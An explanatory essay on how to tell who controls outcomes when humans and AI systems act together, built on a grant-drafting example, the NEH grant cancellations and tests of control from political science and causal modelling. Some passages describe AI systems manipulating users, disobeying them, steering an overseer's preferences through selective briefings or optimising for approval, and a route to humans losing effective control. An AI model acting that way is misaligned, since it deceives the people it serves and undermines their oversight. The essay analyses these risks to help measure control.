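# Who is in control when humans and AI systems act together: the tests and what they show

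## What does it mean to be in control?

Controlling an outcome roughly means being able to decide what it should be and then bring it about. When a human and an AI system act together, it can be unclear which of them can do that. The human may have formal authority and give the final approval while the software does most of the work leading up to it. Economists and historians encountered this problem before AI, in firms where managers act for shareholders and in royal courts where someone else governed in the king's name.

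Suppose an AI system reads grant applications, ranks them and drafts a letter of award or refusal for each one. A minister signs all the letters, 1,000 a year. Who controls the grants?

Signing the awards and drafting them are both poor tests of who controls the grants, and they give conflicting answers. The minister passes the first test, since no award is valid without the minister's signature and the minister may withhold it. The AI system passes the second, since its drafts settle who gets the money and the minister seldom changes them. But the first test would give a minister who signs a stack of unread letters as much control as one who studies every file, and the second would put a clerk who types up what the minister dictates in control of the grants.

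Something close to this happened in the United States in April 2025, when the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship and public history, cancelled most of the grants it had awarded under President Biden. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) later reconstructed how the grants were chosen and cancelled. Two young staff members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, drew up the lists. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), without defining the term. The lists came to include about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had been used. He asked DOGE, without success, to spare the grants whose stated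 rationale showed no link to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". DOGE staff then wrote the notices, put his signature on them and sent them from an address outside the agency.

The court found that DOGE staff had exercised "decisive control" over which grants ended, so the signatory did not control the outcome. The court also did not treat the software as the decision-maker. The Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reports that when the government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, the judge answered that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". The ruling concerns legal responsibility and leaves open how far ChatGPT's answers shaped the list. But it suggests that the people in control may be those who wrote the question for ChatGPT and decided what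 to do with the replies.

### Control, authority, influence and responsibility

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, whether or not its holder actually decides. Influence is making some difference to an outcome without being able to determine it. Responsibility is having to answer for an outcome or being the one who may be blamed for it. All three often accompany control, but each can exist without control and without the other two.

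The NEH's governing statute gives the chairperson the authority to end grants, so McDonald had that authority but did not have control. The DOGE staff had control, even though the statute gave them no authority. The agency's own employees had influence without control. DOGE started from their ratings of the grants, then looked for reasons to cancel grants the employees had rated as unrelated to DEI. Control without influence is impossible, because anyone who can reliably bring about an outcome can make a difference to it.

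ChatGPT influenced the grant cancellations by supplying the reasons for them, though nobody had given it the authority to decide anything. McDonald had authority but no influence when DOGE rejected his request. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how a whole civilisation could end up in McDonald's position. Institutions hand over one consequential decision after another, each time for decent reasons, until people keep the formal authority but have lost the effective influence. They present this as a possible route, and stress that delegation alone does not lead there.

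When a minister leaves office, the successor has to answer in parliament for awards that only the predecessor had the right to make. The successor is then responsible for decisions over which they had neither authority nor influence. A person can also have influence without responsibility, as when a professor's glowing reference tips a grant decision that the professor will probably never have to account for.

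The pair that matters most in arguments about AI is responsibility and control. For months the DOGE staff had control and little of the responsibility. Their names were not on the notices, and the government's first disclosure to the court, 27 documents that all came from the NEH, left out their role. It came to light only after a court order and some 3,700 further documents. McDonald was in the opposite position. The notices gave his email address for urgent questions, an early ruling in the litigation bears his name, and the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), a reference article on the case, still describes him as cancelling some 1,400 grants on information from subordinates. He had some choice, since he let DOGE use his name, and he can fairly be held responsible for that. It is less fair to hold him responsible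 for the selection of grants, which he tried to change and could not.

### Setting goals and achieving them

Much of the writing on "loss of control" to AI leaves control undefined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able both to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already certain to come about, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states.

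Each condition excludes some cases. Aiming to travel faster than light doesn't put anyone in control, because the goal is unattainable, and neither does aiming to win a fair lottery, because nobody can do so reliably. The foregone-conclusion clause excludes people who want the sun to rise and count the sunrise as a success. Similarly, if the minister wants the department to spend its grants budget by December, and the department would do so whoever signed the letters, the spent budget is not evidence of the minister's control.

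In this sense, a party can be in control of particular goals. Chin and colleagues write f(g, s) = yes when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it, where a "system" is whatever people, machines and rules the goal-setter uses. A party is in control of g if it has such an s available. It may then control g but not h, even when h is a step towards g. For example, a minister might control how much money goes to rural schools but not which schools get it. Since f concerns ability, f(g, s) can be "yes" even when a particular attempt fails.

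The first of their four requirements is the ability to set goals and reset them as circumstances change. A minister who decides to favour rural applicants fails this requirement if nobody can change the drafting system's criteria until the contract comes up for renewal.

The second is a working control loop, a cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening like the one in a thermostat. A minister senses through summaries and reports, and intervenes by signing a draft or sending it back. If the minister never learns what happened to last year's money, the loop is broken, even if they read this year's drafts carefully.

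Control also requires capacity. Chin and colleagues take this idea from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs enough possible responses to match the disturbances it faces. A weak heater fails in a blizzard, and a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year fails in any weather. The relevant capacity is what a system will actually use, which may be far less than it has on paper. The minister may reject any of the 1,000 drafts, but reading them all would mean about four every working day, which at two hours a file would fill the day. If the minister has time for only one file in ten, the minister has the capacity to judge only 100 of them.

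The last requirement is that the goals of the parts align with the goals of the whole. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that sets routes and schedules, and perhaps pays a bonus for punctuality, but leaves the driving to its drivers. The company is in control of its deliveries as long as the drivers' goals serve its own where the two meet, and the drivers' other goals are irrelevant. The drafting system is to the minister roughly what a driver is to the company. If its developers have tuned it to produce letters that ministers will sign, rather than letters that fund the projects the minister wants funded, the requirement fails even if the minister signs every letter. There is a trade-off with capacity, because wide discretion helps a driver or a piece of software cope with surprises but also leaves more room to pursue the wrong goal.

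Chin and colleagues count anything that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way as a goal-setter, conscious or not, so the AI system could be in control of the grants, and nobody has to settle whether it has a mind. They also hold that humans can lose control without an AI system gaining it. If thousands of machine-written applications swamped the ministry and nobody could tell the good from the bad, perhaps no one would control the grants.

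A weakness of the definition is that it leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so a minister with low enough standards will nearly always count as being in control.

### Power over others and control of the machine

The classic alternative comes from sociology. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) defines power (*Macht*) as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. The narrower concept of rule (*Herrschaft*, or "imperative control" in the English translation) is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. A big bank that can force smaller banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has rule only if they will probably obey its orders because they are orders, whatever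 the content.

Weber's definitions are about getting one's way with other people. Chin and colleagues deliberately drop that element, because control over one's surroundings is worth little if it does not deliver what one wants. A farmer who cannot cook, for example, goes hungry even after a good harvest. They also add the forming of the will, which Weber takes for granted. If the AI system's briefings had persuaded the minister to want exactly the grants it was going to propose, the minister might still have power in Weber's sense, because the minister would prevail if someone resisted. But it is much less clear that the minister set those goals.

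Weber is most useful on the gap between title and obedience. Rule in his sense exists only where people probably comply, so it is not the same as formal authority. McDonald, the acting chairman, told DOGE by email that it should let certain grants continue, and DOGE did not, so on that matter he had formal authority but did not rule in Weber's sense. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, applies the distinction to companies that deploy AI agents and argues that leverage moves to whoever sets an agent's objective and permissions. The NEH case fits this argument well enough, since much of Fox's leverage came from writing the prompt. Shariff also proposes ways to measure the gap between documented and practised authority but has not yet tested them.

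In AI policy, "control" usually means control of the AI system itself. Humans lose control in this sense when they can no longer constrain or oversee what the system does. Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They draw on research on company boards, where control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and reserve the word for technical and operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation. They use "oversight" for later review and for the work of policy and governance. They also warn that a person whose job is to approve decisions a computer has already made adds only a "veneer" of human oversight.

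Controlling an AI system doesn't guarantee control of the outcome, and isn't always necessary for it. A minister who can switch off the drafting system, but has no staff left to write the letters without it, controls the software and may not control the grants. Another minister might not know how to constrain the software and still get the intended grants year after year, because the developers built it well. The broader definition is therefore better for deciding who controls an outcome, and control of the AI system is one of several means to that end.

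### Principals, delegates and four tests

A principal is a party on whose behalf another party, the delegate, acts. Economists call the delegate an "agent", but in computing that word now means software that acts with some independence. The minister is the principal and the drafting system is the delegate, though the minister is also a delegate of parliament and the voters. These labels show who is supposed to serve whom, but they do not show who is in control. Weber observed a century ago that rulers and their staff often appear formally as the servants or agents of the people they rule, and that this does not make the relationship any less authoritarian.

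Four main tests are meant to identify who is in control, however the roles are labelled. Under the preference test, control belongs to whoever's wishes the grants follow when the minister and the AI system favour different applicants. Under the reversal test, it belongs to whoever could stop a grant or undo it. Under the goals test, it belongs to whoever set the aims that the grants serve. Under the information test, it belongs to whoever decides what the other party gets to know before choosing.

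## Whose preferences do outcomes follow?

In the simplest form of the preference test, whoever regularly gets what they want is in control. Applying it takes only a record of what each party wanted and what happened. Suppose the minister has a view on each of the 1,000 applications, and the AI system's "preference" means the decision it drafts. The minister agrees with the draft on 940 applications. Of the other 60, the draft stands in 48 and the minister's view prevails in 12. The minister therefore gets the result they wanted on 952 of the 1,000 applications, or 95.2%, and so appears to be in control.

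But the system's drafts stood 988 times, so by the same test the system is slightly more in control than the minister. Both scores are high mainly because the minister's and the system's preferences usually match.

### Power and luck

The political philosopher Brian Barry made the general objection, in an article called "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?", that people can get what they want without making any difference to what happens. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes his definitions. Luck is how likely you are to get your way if you do nothing, and decisiveness is how much trying would add to that chance. Power is the ability to overcome resistance, so an actor who could defeat more opposition has more power. Mexico will get its way more often than Costa Rica if its interests happen to be closer to those of the United States, but that only makes it luckier, not more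 powerful.

Applying this to the grants requires an assumption about what would have happened without the minister. If every draft had gone out unchanged, the minister would still have got the result they wanted in 940 of the 1,000 cases, so their luck is 94% and their decisiveness only 1.2 percentage points. The system is compared with a ministry where the minister decides every case alone. The results would still have matched 940 of the drafts, so the system's luck is also 94%, but its decisiveness is 4.8 points. The drafts changed four times as many outcomes as the minister's objections did, even though the minister's score of 95.2% and the system's 98.8% are almost equal.

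This still doesn't measure power. The minister may have let 48 disagreements go because they didn't matter much, and might have won all of them by insisting. The direct test would be to change what one party wants and see whether the grants change too.

The political scientist Keith Dowding took up Barry's distinction and argued that luck need not be random. Because of how their society works, some groups get what they want without having to act, which Dowding calls "systematic luck". The main example is capitalists, who do not need to prevent a move to a socialist economy because governments that face elections every few years cannot risk the upheaval. Dowding thinks the difference between systematic luck and power is empirical, since powerful capitalists can respond if someone challenges their interests and merely lucky ones cannot. The distinction also helps avoid the "blame fallacy",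 his term for inferring that if some people are powerless, someone powerful must be stopping them.

Lukes and Haglund reply that calling this luck hides power. Capitalists constrain politicians just by doing business, because a government's chances of re-election depend on how they invest. An investor can put people out of work without intending to or knowing who they are, and Lukes and Haglund see no reason to deny that this is power. Winning a lottery once is luck, but when outcomes match a group's interests year after year, something must be producing the match, and calling it luck doesn't explain what. They point to the Scandinavian countries, whose different record on incomes and welfare suggests that political choices affect how much power capitalists have. Dowding (2003), in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, had already defended the concept of systematic luck against Barry's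 criticism, arguing that it gives empirical research a better foundation.

In the grants case, the dispute affects how to interpret the 940 agreements. If the minister tried several systems and bought the one that agreed with them most, the agreements are largely the minister's doing, and calling them luck understates the minister's control. If the minister inherited the system from a predecessor with similar tastes, "luck" seems right, and a successor with different tastes may find that the office brings little control. The tally is 940 in either case, so Barry is right that it doesn't show who is in control, and Lukes and Haglund are right that one has to ask where the agreement came from.

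### Counting conflicts

An obvious improvement is to count only the conflicts. When the minister and the system favour the same applicant, we would expect that applicant to win whichever of them is in control, so only their disagreements are evidence of whose preference carries more weight. The minister wins 12 of the 60 conflicts, or 20%, and the system wins 80%. Michael McDonald's email to DOGE is useful evidence in the humanities grants case for the same reason. If McDonald had wanted to cancel the same grants as DOGE, his signature on the notices would have made him look in control.

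The count leaves out conflicts that nobody raised. A minister with time to read one file in ten will sign many letters without forming a view, and a clerk may log each signature as an agreement. If the minister would have objected to another 100 drafts after reading the files, there are 160 conflicts, and the minister wins 7.5% of them. The ministry could estimate the hidden conflicts by asking the minister to decide a random sample of applications before seeing the drafts. This would still miss conflicts over grants that nobody applied for because the published criteria ruled them out.

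Some disagreements also matter more than others. If the minister's 12 victories are over grants of £5 million each and the 48 defeats are over grants of £50,000 each, the minister has decided where about 96% of the disputed money goes. A minister who objects mainly to decisions about big grants may be using their control sensibly.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of conflicts. If the 60 conflicts are a fair sample of how such disputes go, a standard 95% confidence interval for the minister's win rate runs from about 12% to 32%, which is enough to show that the system usually prevails. With one win in five conflicts, the rate is still 20%, but the interval runs from about 4% to 62%, which is too wide to show who usually prevails. As the software gets better at predicting the minister's wishes, there will be fewer conflicts to count and the estimate will become less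 certain.

### Who gets their way in American politics?

The closest precedent is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page asked whether US policy follows the wishes of average citizens, the affluent or organised interest groups. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each, they estimated support among people at the middle (50th percentile) and near the top (90th) of the income distribution, counted the major interest groups on each side, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

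Each group's position predicted policy when tested alone. Gilens and Page also put all three groups into one regression, which estimates how adoption varies with one group's support while the others' positions stay fixed. In that regression, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficients were 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups (reprinted in Bashir, 2015, *Testing Inferences about American Politics*). If support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, the estimated chance of adoption rose from about 18% to 45%. The same rise among average citizens made almost no difference.

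Average citizens often get what they want because they often want what the affluent want. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence", and in Barry's terms it makes average citizens lucky.

Using the same data, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of average and affluent citizens agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 90%, according to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016). Bashir found that average citizens got their way on 47% of the 185 proposals on which the groups split, or about 87, and the affluent on about 98. That 47% is much higher than the minister's 20%, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that average citizens generally lose when the two groups disagree.

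Some of the 47% may also be luck. In 107 of the 185 disputes, the affluent wanted a change and average citizens did not, and American institutions make change difficult. Average citizens could have won many of those disputes because Congress did nothing, regardless of what anyone wanted.

Bashir also tested the regression on artificial data with the same correlations as the real data, setting the true coefficient for average citizens at about 0.4, more than half the coefficient for the affluent. In over 20% of trials, the regression still estimated the coefficient for average citizens as essentially zero. When two groups want nearly the same things, it is hard to determine by regression whose preferences policy follows.

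Researchers then debated how much disagreements between the middle and the affluent matter. Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that even where the two groups diverge, policy ends up roughly where it would if politicians followed the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that the affluent were twice as likely to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this finding came from 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. Even 20 outcomes could matter a great deal, because the two groups disagree on issues including taxes, trade and corporate regulation.

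The most recent re-analysis suggests that counting who wins when preferences conflict can mislead. Gilens's earlier work looked only at policies where support among rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points, and found that policy responded to the affluent and not to the poor. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, attributes this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of two sets of data disappears or reverses when the sets are combined. Here one set contains the policies that the affluent liked more than the poor did, and the other contains the policies that the poor liked more. Within each set, a policy was more likely to pass the more the poor supported it. But the policies that the affluent liked more passed more often overall and tended to have less support among the poor, so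 combining the sets hid the trend.

Once Enns allowed for this difference between the sets, the estimate for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33 and the estimate for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. Enns doesn't take this as proof that both groups have influence, because the corrected method also indicated that both did in simulated data where only one group affected policy. The groups' preferences were still too similar for the method to separate their effects. Enns concludes that nobody can tell from Gilens's data which income group policy follows.

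The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much this changes the political picture, since policies that the affluent prefer are still more likely to pass (Gelman 2026, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires..."?*). Enns doubts that this is always an advantage. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. A better chance of passing such a cut hardly helps the affluent, most of whom opposed it. Gelman and Enns agree that the very rich probably have much more influence, but people at the 90th percentile are a poor stand-in for them. WEALTHPOL's review of 25 studies, *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?*, found that most show policy responding more to people with higher incomes, though results vary considerably.

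So the evidence no longer supports the claim that average citizens have almost no influence, but it doesn't establish how much they have. The minister's case is easier in one way, because the ministry can record two definite choices on each application instead of estimating the opinions of millions. But a similar confusion could arise if most of the 60 conflicts are over applicants the minister wants to fund but the law makes ineligible. The minister would then lose because of the law, and would lose just as often if a human clerk wrote the drafts.

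### Shaped preferences

So far the minister's preferences have been fixed. Suppose that in January the minister wants to fund village libraries, but the system drafts awards for robotics clubs. Its briefings focus on thriving clubs and empty libraries. By December the minister wants to fund robotics clubs too. The conflicts have disappeared and the minister gets the preferred result every time, although the system's drafts have not changed.

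A perfect match therefore shows little unless one knows whose preferences changed. If the developers had retrained the system to favour libraries, there would also be no conflicts by December, but this time the system would have changed to match the minister.

Lukes and Haglund describe several ways power can shape what people want. People may stop wanting what they think they cannot have, and censorship may leave them with false beliefs. Lukes and Haglund also cite John Gaventa's study of miners in the Appalachians, where mine-owners first won open conflicts, then controlled the agenda, and eventually met little opposition. Anyone who counted conflicts only in that last period would have found few, even though the owners' power was greatest then. Gilens and Page acknowledge a similar gap in their own work, since average citizens and the affluent might agree so often partly because interest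 groups and politicians try to shape opinion.

But people also change their minds for good reasons. If the libraries really are empty, the minister has learned something, and a test that treated every change of mind as a loss of control would give the best scores to ministers who never listen. Researchers have measured how conversations with AI systems shift users' values, but the size of a shift doesn't show whether the user lost control, because that depends on which preferences should count.

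One answer is to use the minister's current preferences, as Barry's definitions and much of economics do. Nobody can then overrule the minister about what the minister wants, but the December minister counts as a complete success. Using the January preferences instead would catch the effect of the briefings but ignore everything the minister learned from them. Earlier influences also shaped the January preferences, perhaps including briefings from civil servants.

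Another answer is to ask what the minister would want if their beliefs were accurate. Dowding gives the example of someone who opposes nuclear power because experts have wrongly told them that it is dangerous and expensive. On this view, the minister's new preference for robotics clubs counts if the briefings were accurate, but not if they left out the libraries that were full. Dowding also argues that people's best interests go beyond the choices they face. The residents of Gary, Indiana, a steel town with filthy air, may have opposed pollution controls for fear of losing their jobs. They would presumably have preferred to have both clean air and jobs, which nationwide controls might have made possible. Similarly, a minister who picks robotics clubs from a list that leaves out libraries has shown only which of the listed options they prefer.

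Lukes and Haglund go further and consider people's interests, which may differ from anything those people want or know about. They accept that judging interests involves value judgments, but think any account of power does. They also doubt that personal wants matter at all in some roles. A judge has the power to sentence a defendant, but the judge's personal wishes are supposed to be irrelevant. Published criteria may likewise lead a minister to fund an opera house they would never visit, and a fair test would count that as the minister getting the preferred result.

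Interests seem the wrong measure of control, though, because people can control outcomes that are bad for them. A minister who insists on funding a hopeless project and gets it funded controls that grant. It makes more sense to start with what the minister wants as minister, then check where that preference came from. One way is to tell the minister how the system chose its examples, have someone else make the case for libraries, and see whether the minister still prefers robotics clubs. If so, the match between the minister's preferences and the grants is better evidence of control, provided that the person arguing for libraries didn't rely on the same system for the facts.

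## What do causal models show about who is in control?

A record of who got their way covers only the preferences that the minister and the system actually had. To judge who was in control, we also need to know what would have happened if either had preferred something else. Causal models are a way to work that out.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one to another means that the first directly affects the second. In a simple graph of the grants, an application's merit affects both the minister's opinion of it and the system's ranking. The ranking determines the draft, the draft and the minister's opinion affect the signature, and the signature determines whether the applicant gets the money.

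An intervention sets one variable, overriding its usual causes, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) sets out the standard notation. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone makes X equal x.

P(grant | minister likes it) and P(grant | do(minister likes it)) can be far apart. Suppose the minister likes half of the applications, and 90% of those win a grant, compared with 10% of the rest. Suppose also that the minister signs every letter unread, and agrees with the system only because both can recognise a good application. Making the minister like an application then doesn't change its chance of a grant, so the gap between 90% and 10% doesn't show that the minister is in control. The first probability is 90%, and the second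 is 50%, the success rate for applications in general. Forcing the change breaks the link between the minister's preferences and the system's. Researchers could not break the similar link between the preferences of average and affluent Americans.

Richens and Everitt also distinguish hard interventions, which fix a variable's value, from soft ones, which replace the rule that produces the value. Making the minister like one particular application is a hard intervention, while making the minister favour libraries from now on is a soft one. Soft interventions are the relevant kind here.

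### The intervention test

In the intervention test, we change only the minister's preferences and count how many grants change. We then restore the minister's preferences, change only the system's (the criteria by which it ranks applications), and count again. Whichever of the two, minister or system, can shift more grants towards their new preferences has more control over the grants.

Suppose 100 grants can go to either village libraries or robotics clubs. The minister and the system both favour clubs at first, and 10 grants go to libraries. The table gives the number of library grants in five imaginary ministries after the minister, the system or both switch to favouring libraries.

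| How the ministry works | Neither switches | Only the minister switches | Only the system switches | Both switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister rewrites the drafts | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| The minister signs unread | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| The minister corrects a few drafts | 10 | 26 | 74 | 90 |
| Either can add a library | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| A library needs the support of both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

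The first three ministries are straightforward. The minister who corrects a few drafts moves 16 grants and the system moves 64, the same one-to-four ratio as in their 60 conflicts.

Where either the minister or the system can add a library, each can bring about library grants but cannot stop the other from doing so. Each of them moves 80 grants, which makes both appear to be fully in control. But if both favour libraries to begin with and the minister switches back to clubs, there are still 90 library grants, because the system goes on adding them.

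Where a library needs the support of both parties, each can block library grants but neither can obtain them without the other. If both favour libraries to begin with, either can reduce the number of grants from 90 to 10 by switching. If neither does, one party switching alone changes nothing, so a test from only that starting point would miss the control each has through blocking. Averaging each party's effect over the other's two possible positions would give a single score, but it would be 40 for both parties in both of these ministries, which hides the difference between obtaining grants and blocking them.

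The result also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. If the system's instructions are to draft whatever the minister wants, its drafts will change when the minister's preferences do, and the minister should be credited with those changes. An experimenter who held the drafts fixed as well as the instructions would see only the corrections that the minister had time to make by hand.

The software half of the test is fairly easy to run. The ministry can copy the system, change its criteria and run it on last year's applications without sending any letters. It can't change the minister's criteria directly, but it could ask the minister to spend a week deciding as a supporter of libraries would, or wait for a natural experiment such as a reshuffle.

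*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) applies a similar test to shutting down an AI system. The test is whether the system would still obey if the human changed their mind. The paper's example is a chatbot rewarded in training for keeping people talking. In one version, it manipulates the user and then does the opposite of whatever the user asks. It has also worked out what the user really values, so it still shuts down whenever that would be best for the user. This chatbot would do very well on the preference test. But the user gets these good results without having control, because if they came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would go on doing the opposite, and they would be worse off than if it had simply shut down.

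### Discovering agents

The intervention test assumes that the system has something like preferences. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to check this by experiment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

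The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse should choose right, because it then finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. A mouse that wants cheese will learn to choose left if the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, or if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way.

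In an ordinary causal graph of this example, the mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each of these three variables a "mechanism variable", which determines how it depends on its causes. These are the mouse's rule for choosing, how slippery the ice is, and where the cheese usually is. A change to a mechanism lasts for run after run, so the mouse can learn about it. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a rule, changes only an ordinary variable and gives the mouse no chance to adapt.

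The discovery procedure starts by finding the arrows. The experimenters hold all but two variables fixed, vary one of the two and see whether the other responds. They find arrows from the ice and the location of the cheese to the mouse's rule.

Kenton and colleagues then identify the mouse's goal by cutting connections in the model. If they make finding cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position was only a means to something else. The cheese leads to nothing further in the model, so it counts as an end. They also cut the link between the mouse's choice and its position. If the mouse then stops adjusting to where the cheese is, it had been adjusting because of what its choice would achieve. The procedure labels the choice a decision and the cheese its goal. They prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions,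 including that agents choose their best option after every change.

### Would the drafts change if signatures had no effect?

Suppose the ministry announces that awards will now go out as drafted, whether or not the minister signs. If the system then starts drafting awards to opera houses that the minister would have refused, its earlier drafts took the minister's signature into account. So the minister was shaping the drafts, even if they hardly ever rejected one. Kenton and colleagues find the same pattern in an example where a human can override a system's choices. The system's decision rule depends on how the override works, because a system that ignored the override would generally do worse.

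If the drafts stay the same, the system may have been proposing what the minister wanted all along, or the minister's opinion may never have affected it. To tell which, the ministry can restore the signature's effect, change the minister's preferences, and see whether the drafts change.

An experimenter could test whether the system is aiming at particular grants by having the awards office fund the applications at the bottom of each ranking instead of the top. A system that aims to get libraries funded would start ranking them last, like the mouse that chooses left on very slippery ice, while software that just sorts applications by keyword would keep ranking them as before.

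The same reasoning applies to the briefings that turned the minister from libraries to robotics clubs. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommendation system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of its users. An earlier analysis had judged this design safe, on the grounds that the system had no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the developers built the model from past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a sign that the system influences people in a goal-directed way. If the briefings would have been different had the minister reacted to them differently, the change in the minister's preferences looks less like a side effect.

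Retraining makes all these questions harder to answer. Kenton and colleagues describe a thermostat whose heater someone has rewired to cool the room. The thermostat does not adapt, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. The finished system is usually frozen, so it does not adapt, but the training process would have produced a different system in a different environment.

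If the ministry stops counting signatures on a Monday, a frozen system may produce the same drafts on Tuesday but different ones next year, after its developers have retrained it on new records. The developers and the software together have then adapted, and the minister's real rival for control may be the developers. A system built on a language model might adapt by Tuesday without retraining if someone mentions the new policy in its instructions. The answer therefore depends on who learns of the change and how long they have to respond.

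### Control variables

Changing one of the millions of numbers inside the drafting system might affect a few grants, and so might a bad night's sleep for the minister, but it would be odd to say that either was in control of the grants. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a way to explain why. Drawing on the philosophers Adina Roskies and John Campbell, List looks for "control variables", which are variables whose changes systematically change an outcome.

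In List's example, a committee member raises an arm to vote "yes". The intention to vote "yes" makes the difference, because without it the arm would have stayed down, and with it the arm would still have gone up in similar circumstances. The exact state of the voter's neurons is too fine-grained to make the difference. Likewise, an AI system has causal control over its actions if the best explanation of them sometimes refers to its goals and representations of the world, and not always to the underlying algorithm.

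List is writing about one system and its own actions, but the idea extends to two parties and a shared outcome. The party in control is the one for which a change in goals systematically changes the grants. This must also hold in similar circumstances, which corresponds to "reliably" in the definition of control and rules out the bad night's sleep. Developers who retrain the system to favour libraries also change millions of numbers, but in a way that makes the drafts follow a goal.

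In the humanities grants case, DOGE's staff had much more control than anyone else by this measure. If Justin Fox had asked ChatGPT about climate change instead of DEI, the list of cancelled grants would presumably have looked very different, whereas Michael McDonald's wish to spare some of them changed nothing. It is less clear how much the list depended on ChatGPT. Someone could find out by asking several other chatbots the same question about the same grants. If they gave much the same answers as ChatGPT, the choice of chatbot made little difference.

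List also warns against seeing choices where a simpler explanation will do. For example, a fixed rule that takes a chess computer from each position to the next explains its play as well as saying that it chooses the best move. If the drafting system only counts keywords, its "preferences" are just those keywords, and it makes more sense to ask who chose them.

### Agency without control

A system can be an agent without being in control. Suppose the ice in the mouse's cage is more slippery, so that the mouse goes where it means to only 55% of the time. It now finds the cheese with probability 0.54 if it chooses right and 0.46 if it chooses left. The mouse still does better by choosing right, and would still switch if the cheese moved, so it is as much an agent as before. But its choice now changes the probability of finding the cheese by only 8 percentage points, down from 40. For Chin and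 colleagues, control requires achieving one's goals reliably, which this mouse cannot do.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) separates whether a system is an agent from how much it can affect and be affected. The paper suggests that a system is an agent if its observations have any effect on its actions, and its actions have any effect on its later observations. It calls an agent's capacity to affect its later observations "empowerment" and its capacity to be affected by them "plasticity", and measures both as flows of information. It proves that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment. If the minister were the drafting system's entire environment, the system's responsiveness to the minister and the minister's power to shape the system's output would be the same quantity.

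Even a lot of empowerment may not amount to control, because empowerment ignores the direction of the effect. Software might fund clubs whenever the minister asks for libraries, and libraries whenever the minister asks for clubs. A change in the minister's preferences would then move 80 grants, all of them the wrong way. The intervention test should therefore count only movement towards the new preference. In this case, the minister could gain control just by learning how the software responds, and then asking for clubs to get libraries.

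The discovery procedure also fails when a human and a robot share exactly the same goal. It assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is wrong. It would therefore not help determine whether a minister or an AI system was in control if both had the goal of awarding exactly the same grants.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, objects that the earlier paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are included. The procedure also gives only a yes-or-no answer, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues consider it too theoretical to use in practice.

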